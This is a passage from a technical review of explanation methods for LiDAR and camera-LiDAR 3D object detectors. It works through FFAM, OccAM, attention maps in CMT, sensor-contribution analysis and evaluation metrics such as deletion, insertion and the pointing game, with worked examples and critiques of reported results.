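Each of the $r$ rows of $W$ is a "concept", a pattern of channel values that tend to occur together. Each row of $H$ gives the amount of each concept in one voxel. Negative entries aren't allowed, so concepts can't cancel each other out, which favours patterns that resemble parts of objects. Liu and colleagues suggest wheels, doors and number plates as examples, but they don't test whether individual concepts correspond to such parts.

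They then add up the concept weights of each voxel:

$$V_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r} H_{ij}.$$

The reasoning is that voxels with important evidence activate more concepts. But $V_i$ sums the concept weights instead of counting the active concepts, so a voxel with a weight of 3 on one concept scores the same as a voxel with a weight of 1 on each of three.

Take four voxels with three channels each, and two concepts, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$.

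| Voxel | Features | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car, rear corner | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Parked car, tailgate | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Road | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next car, rear corner | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The factorisation is exact. For example, the first voxel is $2\times(1,0,1) + 1\times(0,1,1) = (2,1,3)$. The corner ranks above the tailgate and the road, but both cars' corners have the same value because no step so far depends on the box.

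### Narrowing the map to one box

To explain a single detection, FFAM uses the gradient of a loss. The detection $d$ is a list of numbers that includes the box's centre, size and confidence, and the loss is its distance from a baseline detection $d_b$ in which every number is zero:

$$\ell = \lVert d - d_b\rVert_1, \qquad \omega_i = \sum_{k=1}^{C}\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial F_{ik}}\right|, \qquad m_i = \Phi(\omega)_i\,\Phi(V)_i.$$

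The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Here $\omega_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to voxel $i$, $m_i$ is the voxel's final score, and $\Phi$ now stands for normalisation. The example below normalises by dividing by the largest value. Its last two columns use a different factorisation with exactly the same product $HW$, in which the second concept is a quarter as long and its weights are four times as large.

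| Voxel | $\omega$ | $V$ | Score $m$ | $V$, rescaled | $m$, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car, rear corner | 0.4 | 3 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Parked car, tailgate | 0.2 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Road | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Next car, rear corner | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The gradient removes the neighbouring car from the map, as it did in ODAM. But the road now scores as high as the tailgate, even though the detector and the scan are unchanged. The published formulas don't specify the length of the concept vectors, so $V$ depends on the scale at which the NMF algorithm stops. Scaling every concept vector to length 1 would remove this ambiguity.

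ODAM multiplies each channel's gradient by the same channel's value and adds up the products, whereas FFAM adds up the gradients and the concept weights separately and multiplies the totals. Suppose a voxel has one channel with a value of 5 that doesn't affect the box, and another with a value of 0 and a gradient of 0.4. ODAM gives the voxel a score of zero, but FFAM can give it a high score. FFAM also takes absolute values of the gradients, so evidence against a detection looks the same as evidence for it.

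### What the loss adds together

The gradient of an absolute value is 1 or −1, however large the value is, so a 10 cm shift of the box, a 10 cm change in its length and a 0.1 change in its confidence count equally in the loss. Heading, which Liu and colleagues include among the attributes they explain, is measured in radians, so a turn of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) also counts the same. OccAM's similarity measure also has to weigh metres against radians, but it has a specific rule for each. FFAM uses whatever units the detector outputs.

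Six of the numbers are in metres and only one is a confidence, so position and size may well dominate the map. This is especially likely for confident detections if the confidence has passed through a sigmoid, which shrinks the gradients of high scores. An engineer who wants to know why the detector predicted a car could get a map that mostly explains the box's position and size.

Effects on different attributes can also cancel. Suppose that raising a feature by one unit moves the box 10 cm in the positive $y$ direction (sideways) and raises the confidence by 0.1. If the car has a positive $y$ coordinate, the box moves away from zero, and the loss rises by $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. If the car is on the other side of the sensor, the box moves towards zero, and the loss changes by $-0.1 + 0.1 = 0$, so the same feature appears to have no effect.

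Both problems disappear if the loss contains only one attribute, which FFAM allows. Separate maps for confidence and position would be easier to interpret than the combined one, and each takes only one more backward pass. The factorisation doesn't depend on the box, so all the maps of a scan can share it.

### From voxels back to points

Part-A2's 3D network halves the resolution twice before the third block, so each voxel in that block spans four input voxels along each axis, or 20 cm if the input voxels are 5 cm across.

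FFAM gives each point a weighted average of the scores of nearby filled voxels:

$$s_p = \frac{\sum_{v} \Psi(\delta_v)\, m_v}{\sum_{v} \Psi(\delta_v)}, \qquad \Psi(\delta) \propto e^{-\delta^2/2}.$$

Here $\delta_v$ is the Manhattan distance from the point's own voxel to voxel $v$, which is the number of steps along the three axes. The weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.61 : 0.14 for distances of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a point's own voxel has a score of 1, a filled voxel one step away has 0.33, another two steps away has 0.08 and all other voxels nearby are empty. The point gets

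$$\frac{1 + 0.61\times 0.33 + 0.14\times 0.08}{1 + 0.61 + 0.14} \approx 0.70.$$

The smoothing step leaves out empty voxels rather than counting them as zeros, so a lone voxel on a distant pedestrian keeps its full score. It measures distances between voxels rather than from each point, so all points in the same voxel get the same score and the map gains no finer detail.

The default setting uses up to 16 voxels within two steps. That range contains 25 positions, but a flat, one-voxel-thick surface parallel to the grid fills only 13 of them, so the 16-voxel limit probably matters little for most car panels.

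### How much each step contributes

Liu and colleagues tested the steps on SECOND with KITTI data. Their deletion test tracks how quickly the predicted box loses overlap with the annotated one, so a lower result is better. "Explanation accuracy" is the overlap between the high-scoring points and the points inside the annotated box, so a map scores highest when it covers the object and nothing else, even if the detector also used the surroundings.

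| Version | Deletion | Explanation accuracy | Highest-scoring point inside the box | Share of score inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients only | 0.082 | 0.252 | 93.3% | 56.7% |
| Gradients and upsampling | 0.076 | 0.335 | 95.7% | 56.3% |
| Full method, 16 concepts | 0.069 | 0.313 | 98.1% | 64.4% |
| Full method, 64 concepts (default) | 0.071 | 0.391 | 99.1% | 66.4% |

The gradients alone reach a deletion score of 0.082, and the other two steps together improve it by only 0.011. OccAM scored 0.286 in the same test, so the gradients account for about 95% of FFAM's advantage over it.

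The factorisation seems to concentrate the scores on the object. With either 16 or 64 concepts, the share of the score inside the box rises by at least 8 percentage points. That doesn't necessarily make the map more faithful. In the insertion test, where higher is better, the gradients alone reached 0.909 and the default method 0.907. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector relies partly on an object's surroundings, which rank lower in the more compact maps. If so, the two added steps make the map look cleaner by lowering the scores of evidence that the detector used.

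Upsampling has a clearer benefit when factorisation is also used. Using only the point's own voxel gave an explanation accuracy of 0.161 and a deletion score of 0.091. Averaging over neighbours within two steps improved these to 0.313 and 0.069, and extending the range to three steps brought no further gain. The scores without neighbours are worse than those for gradients alone. If the two experiments used otherwise identical settings, this suggests that factorisation without upsampling can make explanations worse.

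For the layer, Liu and colleagues chose the third block because it did best on most measures, although explanation accuracy was highest for the fourth (0.208, compared with 0.161 for the third). The deletion score improved from 0.167 for the first block to 0.091 for the third and was about the same for the fourth, at 0.093.

### The odd result at 64 concepts

The number of concepts, $r$, should affect the result gradually, if at all. Liu and colleagues report the following figures.

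| Concepts | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation accuracy | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.391 | 0.306 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

Explanation accuracy is almost constant across the five settings except at 64, where it jumps and the deletion score is slightly worse than at any other setting. At the other four settings, explanation accuracy is below the 0.335 that gradients and upsampling reach without factorisation, so only the result at 64 supports the claim that factorisation improves it. The figures are the same in Liu and colleagues' May 2024 preprint and the published NeurIPS version.

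That setting almost certainly equals the number of channels in the layer. *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (2022) lists 64 channels for the third stage of PV-RCNN's 3D network, and *From Points to Parts* gives the same number for Part-A2. Chen and colleagues say that SECOND shares its 3D network with both. Liu and colleagues' released code also builds on OpenPCDet, a common toolbox for these detectors.

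With 64 concepts for 64 channels, the factorisation can treat every channel as its own concept without compressing anything, so that $W$ is the identity matrix and $H = F$. The approximation is then exact, and $V$ is the sum of a voxel's channel values. Image methods, by contrast, use NMF to reduce many channels to fewer concepts, as *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes. An engineer could calculate the channel sum without NMF and multiply it by the gradients, which would be much closer to ODAM than FFAM's description suggests.

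However, the lack of compression can't fully explain the jump. A factorisation with 128 concepts can also be perfect, by using 64 and leaving the rest at zero, yet its explanation accuracy was only 0.306. Many perfect factorisations exist, and they give different values of $V$, so the algorithm's starting point may matter. The result for 64 may also come from a separate run, since it matches FFAM's main results on KITTI to three decimals, while the result for 16 matches the one from the upsampling experiment. Some other setting may have differed between the runs.

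On Waymo, the method reached an explanation accuracy of 0.388 with CenterPoint, whose third stage also has 64 channels. This makes it less likely that the KITTI result was a quirk of one run, but Liu and colleagues report no Waymo results for other numbers of concepts. Running the method with 60, 64 and 68 concepts from several random starting points, and once with the plain channel sum in place of $V$, would show whether the factorisation contributes anything.

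### Where the method applies

Liu and colleagues describe FFAM as suitable for both one-stage and two-stage detectors, and they applied it to SECOND, PV-RCNN and CenterPoint. It needs the detector's weights and internal features, so an engineer can't use it on a supplier's closed detector. It also needs 3D features, which PointPillars doesn't have. An engineer would have to use the PointPillars pseudo-image or a later grid instead, and would lose the height information that distinguishes FFAM from the image methods.

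FFAM appears to have no direct successor so far. The closest newer work on LiDAR detectors, *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, returns to applying Integrated Gradients to the points. Its Saliency-LiDAR method can sum maps across detectors, such as PointPillars and SECOND, and across datasets into one joint map per class. The joint map may help an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses, but an engineer couldn't use it to explain a box from either detector.

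## Attention maps in transformer and camera-LiDAR detectors

FFAM and the gradient methods need a backward pass to estimate which features affected a box. Transformer-based detectors calculate attention weights on every forward pass, which control how much of each part of the sensor data goes into each box. These weights seem to give the same information as the backward pass without extra computation. Many of these detectors also combine LiDAR with cameras, so an engineer may want to know which sensor a detection relied on as well as which points.

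### From a query to a box

Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, use CMT, a detector that takes a LiDAR point cloud and six camera images. Separate networks first convert the data into tokens, each a list of numbers describing one small region. The LiDAR network produces 32,400 tokens, one for each cell of a 180-by-180 bird's-eye-view grid. Each camera adds 4,000, for a total of 56,400.

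Every box starts as an object query, a learned list of numbers that stands for a possible object. The query passes through six decoder layers. In each layer, self-attention exchanges information between the queries, and cross-attention adds information from the tokens. Cross-attention gives token $s$ a weight for query $q$ and then adds up the weighted tokens:

$$a_{q,s} = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_s/\sqrt d}}{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot k_t/\sqrt d}}, \qquad o_q = \sum_s a_{q,s}\, v_s.$$

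The key $k_s$ and the value $v_s$ are two lists of numbers computed from the token, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each layer has eight heads that do this in parallel, each with its own learned keys and values. After the last layer, a small network turns the query into a class, a confidence and a box. Most queries get a low confidence and count as background.

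### Combining the weights into a map

The query that became the parked car has 48 sets of weights, one for each head in each layer. Beemelmanns and colleagues average them:

$$\bar A_{q,s} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s},$$

where $A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s}$ is the weight in layer $\ell$ and head $h$, with $L = 6$ and $H = 8$. The values for one query form the map of one detection. Splitting them by sensor gives a LiDAR map seen from above and a map for each camera image.

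The group's earlier paper, *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023), gives a reason to include all layers. In a camera-only detector, each layer's attention weights concentrated on a different part of a pedestrian or vehicle, so a map from one layer would show only one of these parts. Sharifi (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection*, then worked on explanation tools for detectors with several kinds of sensor.

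Beemelmanns and colleagues make one map for the whole scene by assigning each token the highest value it gets from any confident query. Like Grad-CAM's map, it marks evidence for every car at once.

They also calculate how much of the attention goes to each sensor $m$:

$$C_m = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{s\in F_m} \bar A_{q,s}}{\sum_q \sum_s \bar A_{q,s}},$$

where $F_m$ is the set of tokens from that sensor. With a single query, this is the sensor's share for one box. The number of tokens affects how to read it. If a query gave every token the same weight, LiDAR would get 57% and each camera 7%, so a LiDAR share of 57% doesn't show a preference for LiDAR.

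An attention map can give weight to an empty cell, unlike a score per point, because every cell of the LiDAR grid has a token. It could therefore show that a detection depended on the gap behind a car, if the display includes the grid and not just coloured points. Like other maps seen from above, it doesn't show height.

### Do attention weights explain the output?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention explains the predictions of networks that classify text. They argued that if it does, it should agree with other measures of importance, and moving it to different words should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For one negative review, the network put most weight on "waste", but another set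 of weights that favoured "was" gave practically the same output.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. One part of the network learns to compute the attention weights while the other parts learn to use them, so weights inserted by hand don't show what the trained network would do. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

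To test whether the original weights carry information, they used them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. When recognising diabetes from medical notes, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from another network trained to make similar predictions with different attention (1 is perfect). But on a similar task about anaemia, the weights from that other network did as well as the originals.

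Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some text classifiers hardly need learned attention weights. On one news dataset, replacing them with equal weights lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960. Equal weights would probably harm a detector much more, because every query would receive the same average of the whole scene, which is useless for locating a particular car. The detector must therefore depend on the weights, but they could still be a poor measure of how much each token contributed.

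One reason is that tokens already contain information from their surroundings. Jain and Wallace suspected this in their text networks, where each word's features depend on the rest of the sentence. When they used a simple network that processed words separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. The networks that produce LiDAR and image tokens also mix neighbouring regions, so a high attention weight on the car's corner may partly reflect the kerb beside it.

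Another reason is that the map leaves out the value by which the formula multiplies each weight. Suppose the parked car's query uses only two tokens, and the car score is the sum of their contributions.

| Token | Attention weight | Effect of its value on the car score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Camera | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

LiDAR gets 80% of the attention but contributes only 17% of the score. Attention weights are never negative, so a token whose value lowers the score would also look like supporting evidence.

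Researchers still disagree about whether attention is a good attribution signal. *EIVE* (2026), a method for 2D detection transformers, treats cross-attention as a natural attribution signal for each object. On image classifiers, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) found that attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, did worse than three other methods in removal tests, scoring 0.27 on ImageNet compared with 0.38 for the best method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods and found that rollout gave stable maps that located objects poorly. But rollout follows self-attention between image patches, while the detector maps use cross-attention from a query to the sensor data, so tests on the detectors themselves are more relevant.

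### Removing what the map marks

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran such a test on the nuScenes validation set. They removed a growing share of the LiDAR grid cells and image pixels, starting with those that had the most attention, and tracked the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in the boxes. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly. They then repeated the test starting with the cells and pixels that had the least attention, in which case the score should stay high. The table gives the area under each NDS curve. A detector that kept its full score of 0.729 throughout would reach about 73.

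| Map | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.19 | 52.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 |
| Maximum over layers | 12.89 | 65.52 |
| Mean over layers | 12.22 | 65.65 |
| Last layer only | 11.21 | 64.61 |

All three attention maps clearly beat Grad-CAM. Beemelmanns and colleagues prefer the mean as the best compromise, but its gap between the two columns is 53.43, barely larger than the last layer's 53.40. This weakens the case for including every layer. In their 2023 camera-only study, the last layer did worse than the combined maps, and Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods, so the ranking seems to depend on the detector.

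The test shows that the attention maps highlight regions the detector depends on. It is weaker evidence that they explain individual boxes, because it uses the scene map and the score for all objects. A map that highlighted every detected box might do just as well, since removing those regions would delete the objects. The comparison with random removal can't rule this out because that baseline is too easy to beat.

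A comparison with a perturbation method would also have helped. Beemelmanns and colleagues left out D-RISE because it would have taken too long with so many inputs. However, another team in the same EU project had already adapted D-RISE to a multi-camera detector (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025, *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development*). That version was slow, but a few hundred scenes might have been enough for a comparison.

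### Uncertainty and robustness

An attention map doesn't show whether a box is likely to be right, so Beemelmanns and colleagues added separate estimates of uncertainty. For each coordinate of the box's centre, the detector predicts a variance $\sigma^2$ as well as a position. With $u = \log\sigma^2$, the training loss for one coordinate is

$$\tfrac12\left[(\hat x - x)^2 e^{-u} + u\right],$$

where $\hat x$ is the predicted position and $x$ the true one. The first term penalises the detector for being confidently wrong, and the second for claiming a large uncertainty everywhere. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Heading needs a different distribution because angles wrap around.

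They then adjusted the confidence scores on 30% of the validation set and tested them on the rest. The calibration error, which measures how far confidence differs from the actual share of correct boxes, fell from 11.6 to 1.0. The error in the uncertainty estimates fell by about a third for position but only 8% for heading.

Sometimes hiding all the camera images or the whole point cloud during training made the CMT detector more robust. CMT was tested on MultiCorrupt, a version of nuScenes with ten simulated problems such as fog, missing cameras and misaligned sensors. It was compared with BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR features on a shared bird's-eye-view grid. On the corrupted data, CMT's scores were on average 0.9% higher than BEVFusion's without this training and 7.2% higher with it. The training also raised CMT's NDS on clean data from 0.719 to 0.729.

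The training helped four of the six detectors compared, but made TransFusion slightly worse and BEVFusion clearly worse. CMT was the most robust of the six. Aranjuelo and colleagues list another detector, MEFormer, with a slightly better result of 7.4%.

### The display in the research vehicle

Beemelmanns and colleagues installed a version of the system in karl., a research vehicle at RWTH Aachen University. A dashboard screen shows the detected boxes with their uncertainty, the attention map over the 3D scene, and documents describing the model and its training data. The detector averages 24.4 ms per run on an Nvidia RTX 4090, and 99% of runs finish within 28.8 ms. OccAM needed about 50 s to explain one scan, so attention is far better suited to a live display.

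The vehicle uses a LiDAR-only version of the camera-LiDAR detector tested on nuScenes. To simplify the installation, the team switched off the cameras and used two front-facing LiDARs, a coarser grid of 128 by 128 cells and weights fine-tuned on their own data. The split between LiDAR and cameras is therefore always 100% to 0%. The paper reports no removal test for this version, so the evidence that its maps are faithful comes from a different configuration.

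It also doesn't report testing whether the display helps the person in the car. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) gives a reason to test this. In its experiments with people, attention maps were not effective at increasing trust and reliance, even on tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance.

### How much each sensor contributed

CMT keeps camera and LiDAR tokens separate until cross-attention, which makes it easy to calculate each sensor's share of the attention. BEVFusion joins the features of both sensors and passes them through further convolutions, so it has no per-sensor attention weights.

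*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park et al., 2025) presents a method for splitting a sensor-fusion network's prediction into a contribution from each sensor. The method runs the network once with all sensors and records the ratio of output to input at each activation. It then fixes these ratios, which makes the network linear, and runs the network with one sensor at a time. The outputs from these runs, plus a remainder for constants in the network, add up exactly to the original prediction.

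Suppose a neuron receives 4 from the camera and −1 from LiDAR, and outputs their sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. The method records that the neuron output the full sum of 3, and assigns 4 to the camera and −1 to LiDAR. If the camera failed, the neuron would output 0, not −1. The method divides the existing prediction between the sensors but doesn't predict what would happen without one of them.

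Degrading a sensor is a direct way to answer that question. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) did this on nuScenes in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, without retraining the detector. They blurred parts of the camera images using the shapes of real dirt on lenses, and imitated fog and rain by deleting LiDAR points at random. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over all classes, in percent.

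With both sensors clean, mAP was 68.5. Dirty cameras lowered it to 65.7, and removing 90% of the LiDAR points lowered it to 50.1. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the detector relies more on LiDAR than on the cameras, but the two kinds of damage aren't equally severe, as their results for smaller losses show.

| LiDAR points removed | 0% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
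| LiDAR only | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| LiDAR and clean cameras | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 50.1 |

Dirty cameras did more harm than losing 30% of the LiDAR points. By linear interpolation between the measured values, the dirt did as much harm as losing about 45% of the points. Random deletion doesn't imitate real fog, which would remove distant points more often than near ones and add false returns.

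The single-sensor results support the conclusion better. Cameras alone reached 35.6 and LiDAR alone 64.7. Adding cameras to LiDAR therefore gains 3.8 points, while adding LiDAR to cameras gains 32.9. The Shapley values are 19.7 points for the cameras and 48.8 for LiDAR. These figures probably come from separately trained versions of BEVFusion. If so, they measure how useful each sensor is to a designer, not how much the combined network relies on each one.

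An average also doesn't apply to every object. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the LiDAR detector alone found another 22.4%, and the camera detector alone found 8.6%. The camera-only share was 16.8% for traffic cones and 2.9% for trucks.

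When either sensor is enough to detect an object, a high LiDAR share doesn't mean that the detection would fail without LiDAR. This is especially relevant to CMT, which Beemelmanns and colleagues trained to work with either sensor missing. That training also makes a direct check easier, because inputs with a missing sensor resemble the training data. An engineer could run CMT on each scene once without LiDAR and once without cameras, then match the new boxes to the original ones as OccAM does. These two runs would cover every box in the scene and show whether the attention shares predict which detections disappear. Beemelmanns and colleagues don't report such a test.

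## How the explanations are tested

An engineer can check an attribution map for faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the detector used, and for localisation, which is how far the high scores fall on the object in the box. The two can conflict. If a detector recognises a parked car partly by the gap it leaves in the ground points, a faithful map gives high scores to some of the road points, so its localisation is worse than that of a map that wrongly puts all the high scores on the car.

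*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* lists four further kinds of measure, including robustness and complexity, but treats these two as particularly relevant to object detection. Point-cloud researchers were slow to adopt either. In 2022, Tan and Kotthaus wrote that the field had no accepted criterion and that most earlier work had relied on people judging whether the maps looked right.

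### Dropping points inside the box

Schinagl and colleagues tested OccAM by deleting points in order of their score, as Zheng and colleagues had done with CAD shapes. In a street scan, deleting points at random is too weak a comparison. If a parked car has 260 of a sweep's 120,000 points, deleting 1,000 random points removes only about two points from the car, so almost any attribution map that highlights the car would beat a random order.

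One test of OccAM deletes points only inside the detected boxes and uses the detector's original output as the reference. Each step removes the remaining points with the highest attribution scores from every box, runs the detector again, and measures how much its confidence and its overlap with the original boxes have dropped. The test is then repeated starting with the lowest-scoring points. OccAM did well in both versions. Compared with random deletion, detections got worse faster when the highest-scoring points were removed first and more slowly when the lowest-scoring points were.

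Ordering the points in the box at random is equivalent to giving them all the same score. OccAM does better than this, which shows that its scores add information beyond the box itself. But the test does not cover the scores of points outside the box, where an engineer would look for signs that the detector relies on context. Those signs matter because some detections remained even when the boxes contained no points.

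### Deletion and insertion

Liu and colleagues use a wider test for FFAM, which covers all points within a certain distance of the object. Deletion removes these points in order of their score, and insertion starts with an empty scene and adds them in the same order. Both track the IoU between the detector's box and a reference box $b$, and the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{IoU}\big(b, F(X \setminus T_q)\big)\,dq, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{IoU}\big(b, F(X_0 \cup T_q)\big)\,dq.$$

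Here $X$ is the scan, $X_0$ is the emptied scene, $F$ is the detector and $T_q$ is the highest-scoring fraction $q$ of the nearby points. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. If the IoU started at 1, fell linearly to 0 over the first fifth of the points and stayed there, the deletion score would be 0.1.

The distance limit is twice the diagonal of the object's box. For a car 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, the limit is about 9 m, enough to include the next car in a row and a lot of road.

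It is unclear which box was used as the reference. Liu and colleagues describe it as the annotated box, but they report an insertion score of 0.923 for cars. This score is an average over a curve that starts with an empty scene, so the IoU with all the points restored must be at least that high. For a car 1.6 m wide, an IoU of 0.923 allows a sideways error of only 6 cm, even if the box is otherwise exact. The values would make more sense if the reference were the detector's original box, or if each curve had been rescaled to end at 1.

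IoU also does not measure confidence. If removing the number plate lowers the parked car's score from 0.9 to 0.4 but the box stays in place, the overlap does not change. The D-Deletion measure in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* would register the drop, because it tracks the highest confidence among boxes that have the right class and overlap the target by more than a set threshold. The overlap condition matters in a crowd, because a measure based on class alone stays high when one person disappears but another is still visible.

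The choice of measure may favour FFAM, because FFAM's maps probably emphasise position and size over confidence. OccAM's similarity score also includes confidence, so its maps may rank some points highly because they affect confidence, which this test does not measure.

### Scores for landing on the object

Three other measures in the FFAM comparison concern localisation.

The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring point in an attribution map lies inside the object's annotated box. Schinagl and colleagues report 0.900 for OccAM with PointPillars on KITTI, and 0.972 when they make the boxes 10% larger, so almost three-quarters of the misses were just outside the original box. For a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, the larger box adds about 20 cm at each end and 8 cm on each side. KITTI's boxes leave out the side mirrors of cars, so a highest-scoring point on a mirror counts as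 a miss.

The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. It divides the total score inside the box by the total score in the scene:

$$\text{energy share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{box}} \psi_j}{\sum_{j} \psi_j},$$

where $\psi_j$ is the score of point $j$.

Visual explanation accuracy (VEA) measures the overlap between the object's points and the points whose score exceeds a threshold. It is the number of points in both sets divided by the number in either, calculated for various thresholds.

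Suppose the parked car has 260 points. A map gives 65 of them, at the corners, a score of 1 and the other 195 a score of 0.2. It also gives 1,000 points on the road a score of 0.05 each. The map counts as a hit in the pointing game. The car's scores add up to 104 and the road's to 50, so the energy share is 104/154, or 0.68. The VEA overlap is 65/260, or 0.25, at a threshold of 0.5. It rises to 1 at a threshold of 0.1 and falls to 260/1,260, or 0.21, at a threshold of 0.04.

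A map has a perfect VEA at every threshold only if it marks all of the object's points equally and nothing else. Liu and colleagues conclude from their own maps that SECOND relies mainly on the corners of cars. If that is right, a faithful map of SECOND would mark the corners more strongly than the rest of the car, so it couldn't have a perfect VEA at every threshold.

### Four methods on two detectors

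Liu and colleagues compared FFAM with OccAM and two methods designed for images, Grad-CAM and ODAM. Their tests included the SECOND detector on the KITTI dataset.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Pointing game | Energy share | VEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| ODAM | 0.134 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.633 | 0.179 |
| OccAM | 0.286 | 0.863 | 0.946 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
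| FFAM | 0.071 | 0.907 | 0.991 | 0.664 | 0.391 |

They repeated the tests for CenterPoint on Waymo.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Pointing game | Energy share | VEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.332 | 0.805 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| ODAM | 0.252 | 0.853 | 0.917 | 0.476 | 0.234 |
| OccAM | 0.562 | 0.871 | 0.691 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| FFAM | 0.095 | 0.897 | 0.975 | 0.517 | 0.388 |

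FFAM is ahead on every measure with both detectors. But these figures combine all classes, and cars made up about 84% of SECOND's true positives. FFAM's lead is much smaller for pedestrians and cyclists in the per-class deletion scores on KITTI.

| Deletion | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.373 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| ODAM | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.098 |
| OccAM | 0.311 | 0.146 | 0.167 |
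| FFAM | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.078 |

Grad-CAM's score for pedestrians is close to ODAM's and better than OccAM's, although its highest-scoring point lies on the pedestrian in only 17% of cases. Detections of small objects probably fail early in the test regardless of the order of removal, so the test distinguishes between maps less well for pedestrians than for cars.

### OccAM's contradictory scores

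On KITTI, OccAM's highest-scoring point is inside the correct box 94.6% of the time, but the points in that box receive only 2.3% of the total score. Liu and colleagues attribute the background scores to noise from random masking. A more likely cause, which they didn't test, is that OccAM adds a constant to every point's score. This raises the background's total without changing which point ranks first.

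Two details support this. The energy share falls to 0.4% on Waymo, whose sweeps have more points, as it would if each background point contributed a similar amount. OccAM also averages over thousands of masks, which leaves only a small random error in each score. An engineer could settle this by running more masks, because the random error would shrink and the constant offset would not. Subtracting the average similarity from every score would be a quicker test.

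Grad-CAM doesn't add a constant, so that can't explain why its energy share is just as low. Its highest-scoring point is usually on something other than the detected object.

The constant doesn't explain OccAM's deletion scores either, because deletion and insertion use only the order of the points. With CenterPoint, OccAM has by far the worst deletion score, 0.562, but the second-best insertion score, 0.871. As a simplified example of how a map can do badly on one test and well on the other, suppose a car has 100 of the 1,000 nearby points, and the detector finds it perfectly whenever at least ten of the car's points are present and never otherwise.

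| Order of the points | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| All the car's points first | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Car's points spread evenly through the ranking | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Ten of the car's points first, the rest spread evenly | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A map can get a good insertion score by ranking a few useful points near the top, but a good deletion score requires it to find nearly all the useful points, because any it misses sustain the detection. OccAM's heavy masking suits insertion because it picks out points that can support a detection with little else around them. If the remaining points on the car rank no higher than those on the road, the deletion score will be poor. This would fit the Waymo results, but Liu and colleagues don't report the data that would confirm it, such as the share of each object's points in each tenth of the ranking.

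The even spread in the table represents a random order and still has an insertion score of 0.90. Liu and colleagues don't include a random order in their tables, so it is hard to judge whether an insertion score of 0.8 is good. Kumar and colleagues deleted random LiDAR points, and their results give a rough idea. Averaged from no points removed to all points removed, the LiDAR-only detector would keep about 83% of its original accuracy, assuming that it finds nothing without any points. A random order has the same expected score on deletion and insertion, so both might be around 0.8. Grad-CAM's insertion scores of about 0.8 would then be no better than chance, while every deletion score in the tables would be better. The comparison is loose because Kumar and colleagues used a different detector and dataset and measured average precision instead of IoU.

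### A map that needs no explanation method

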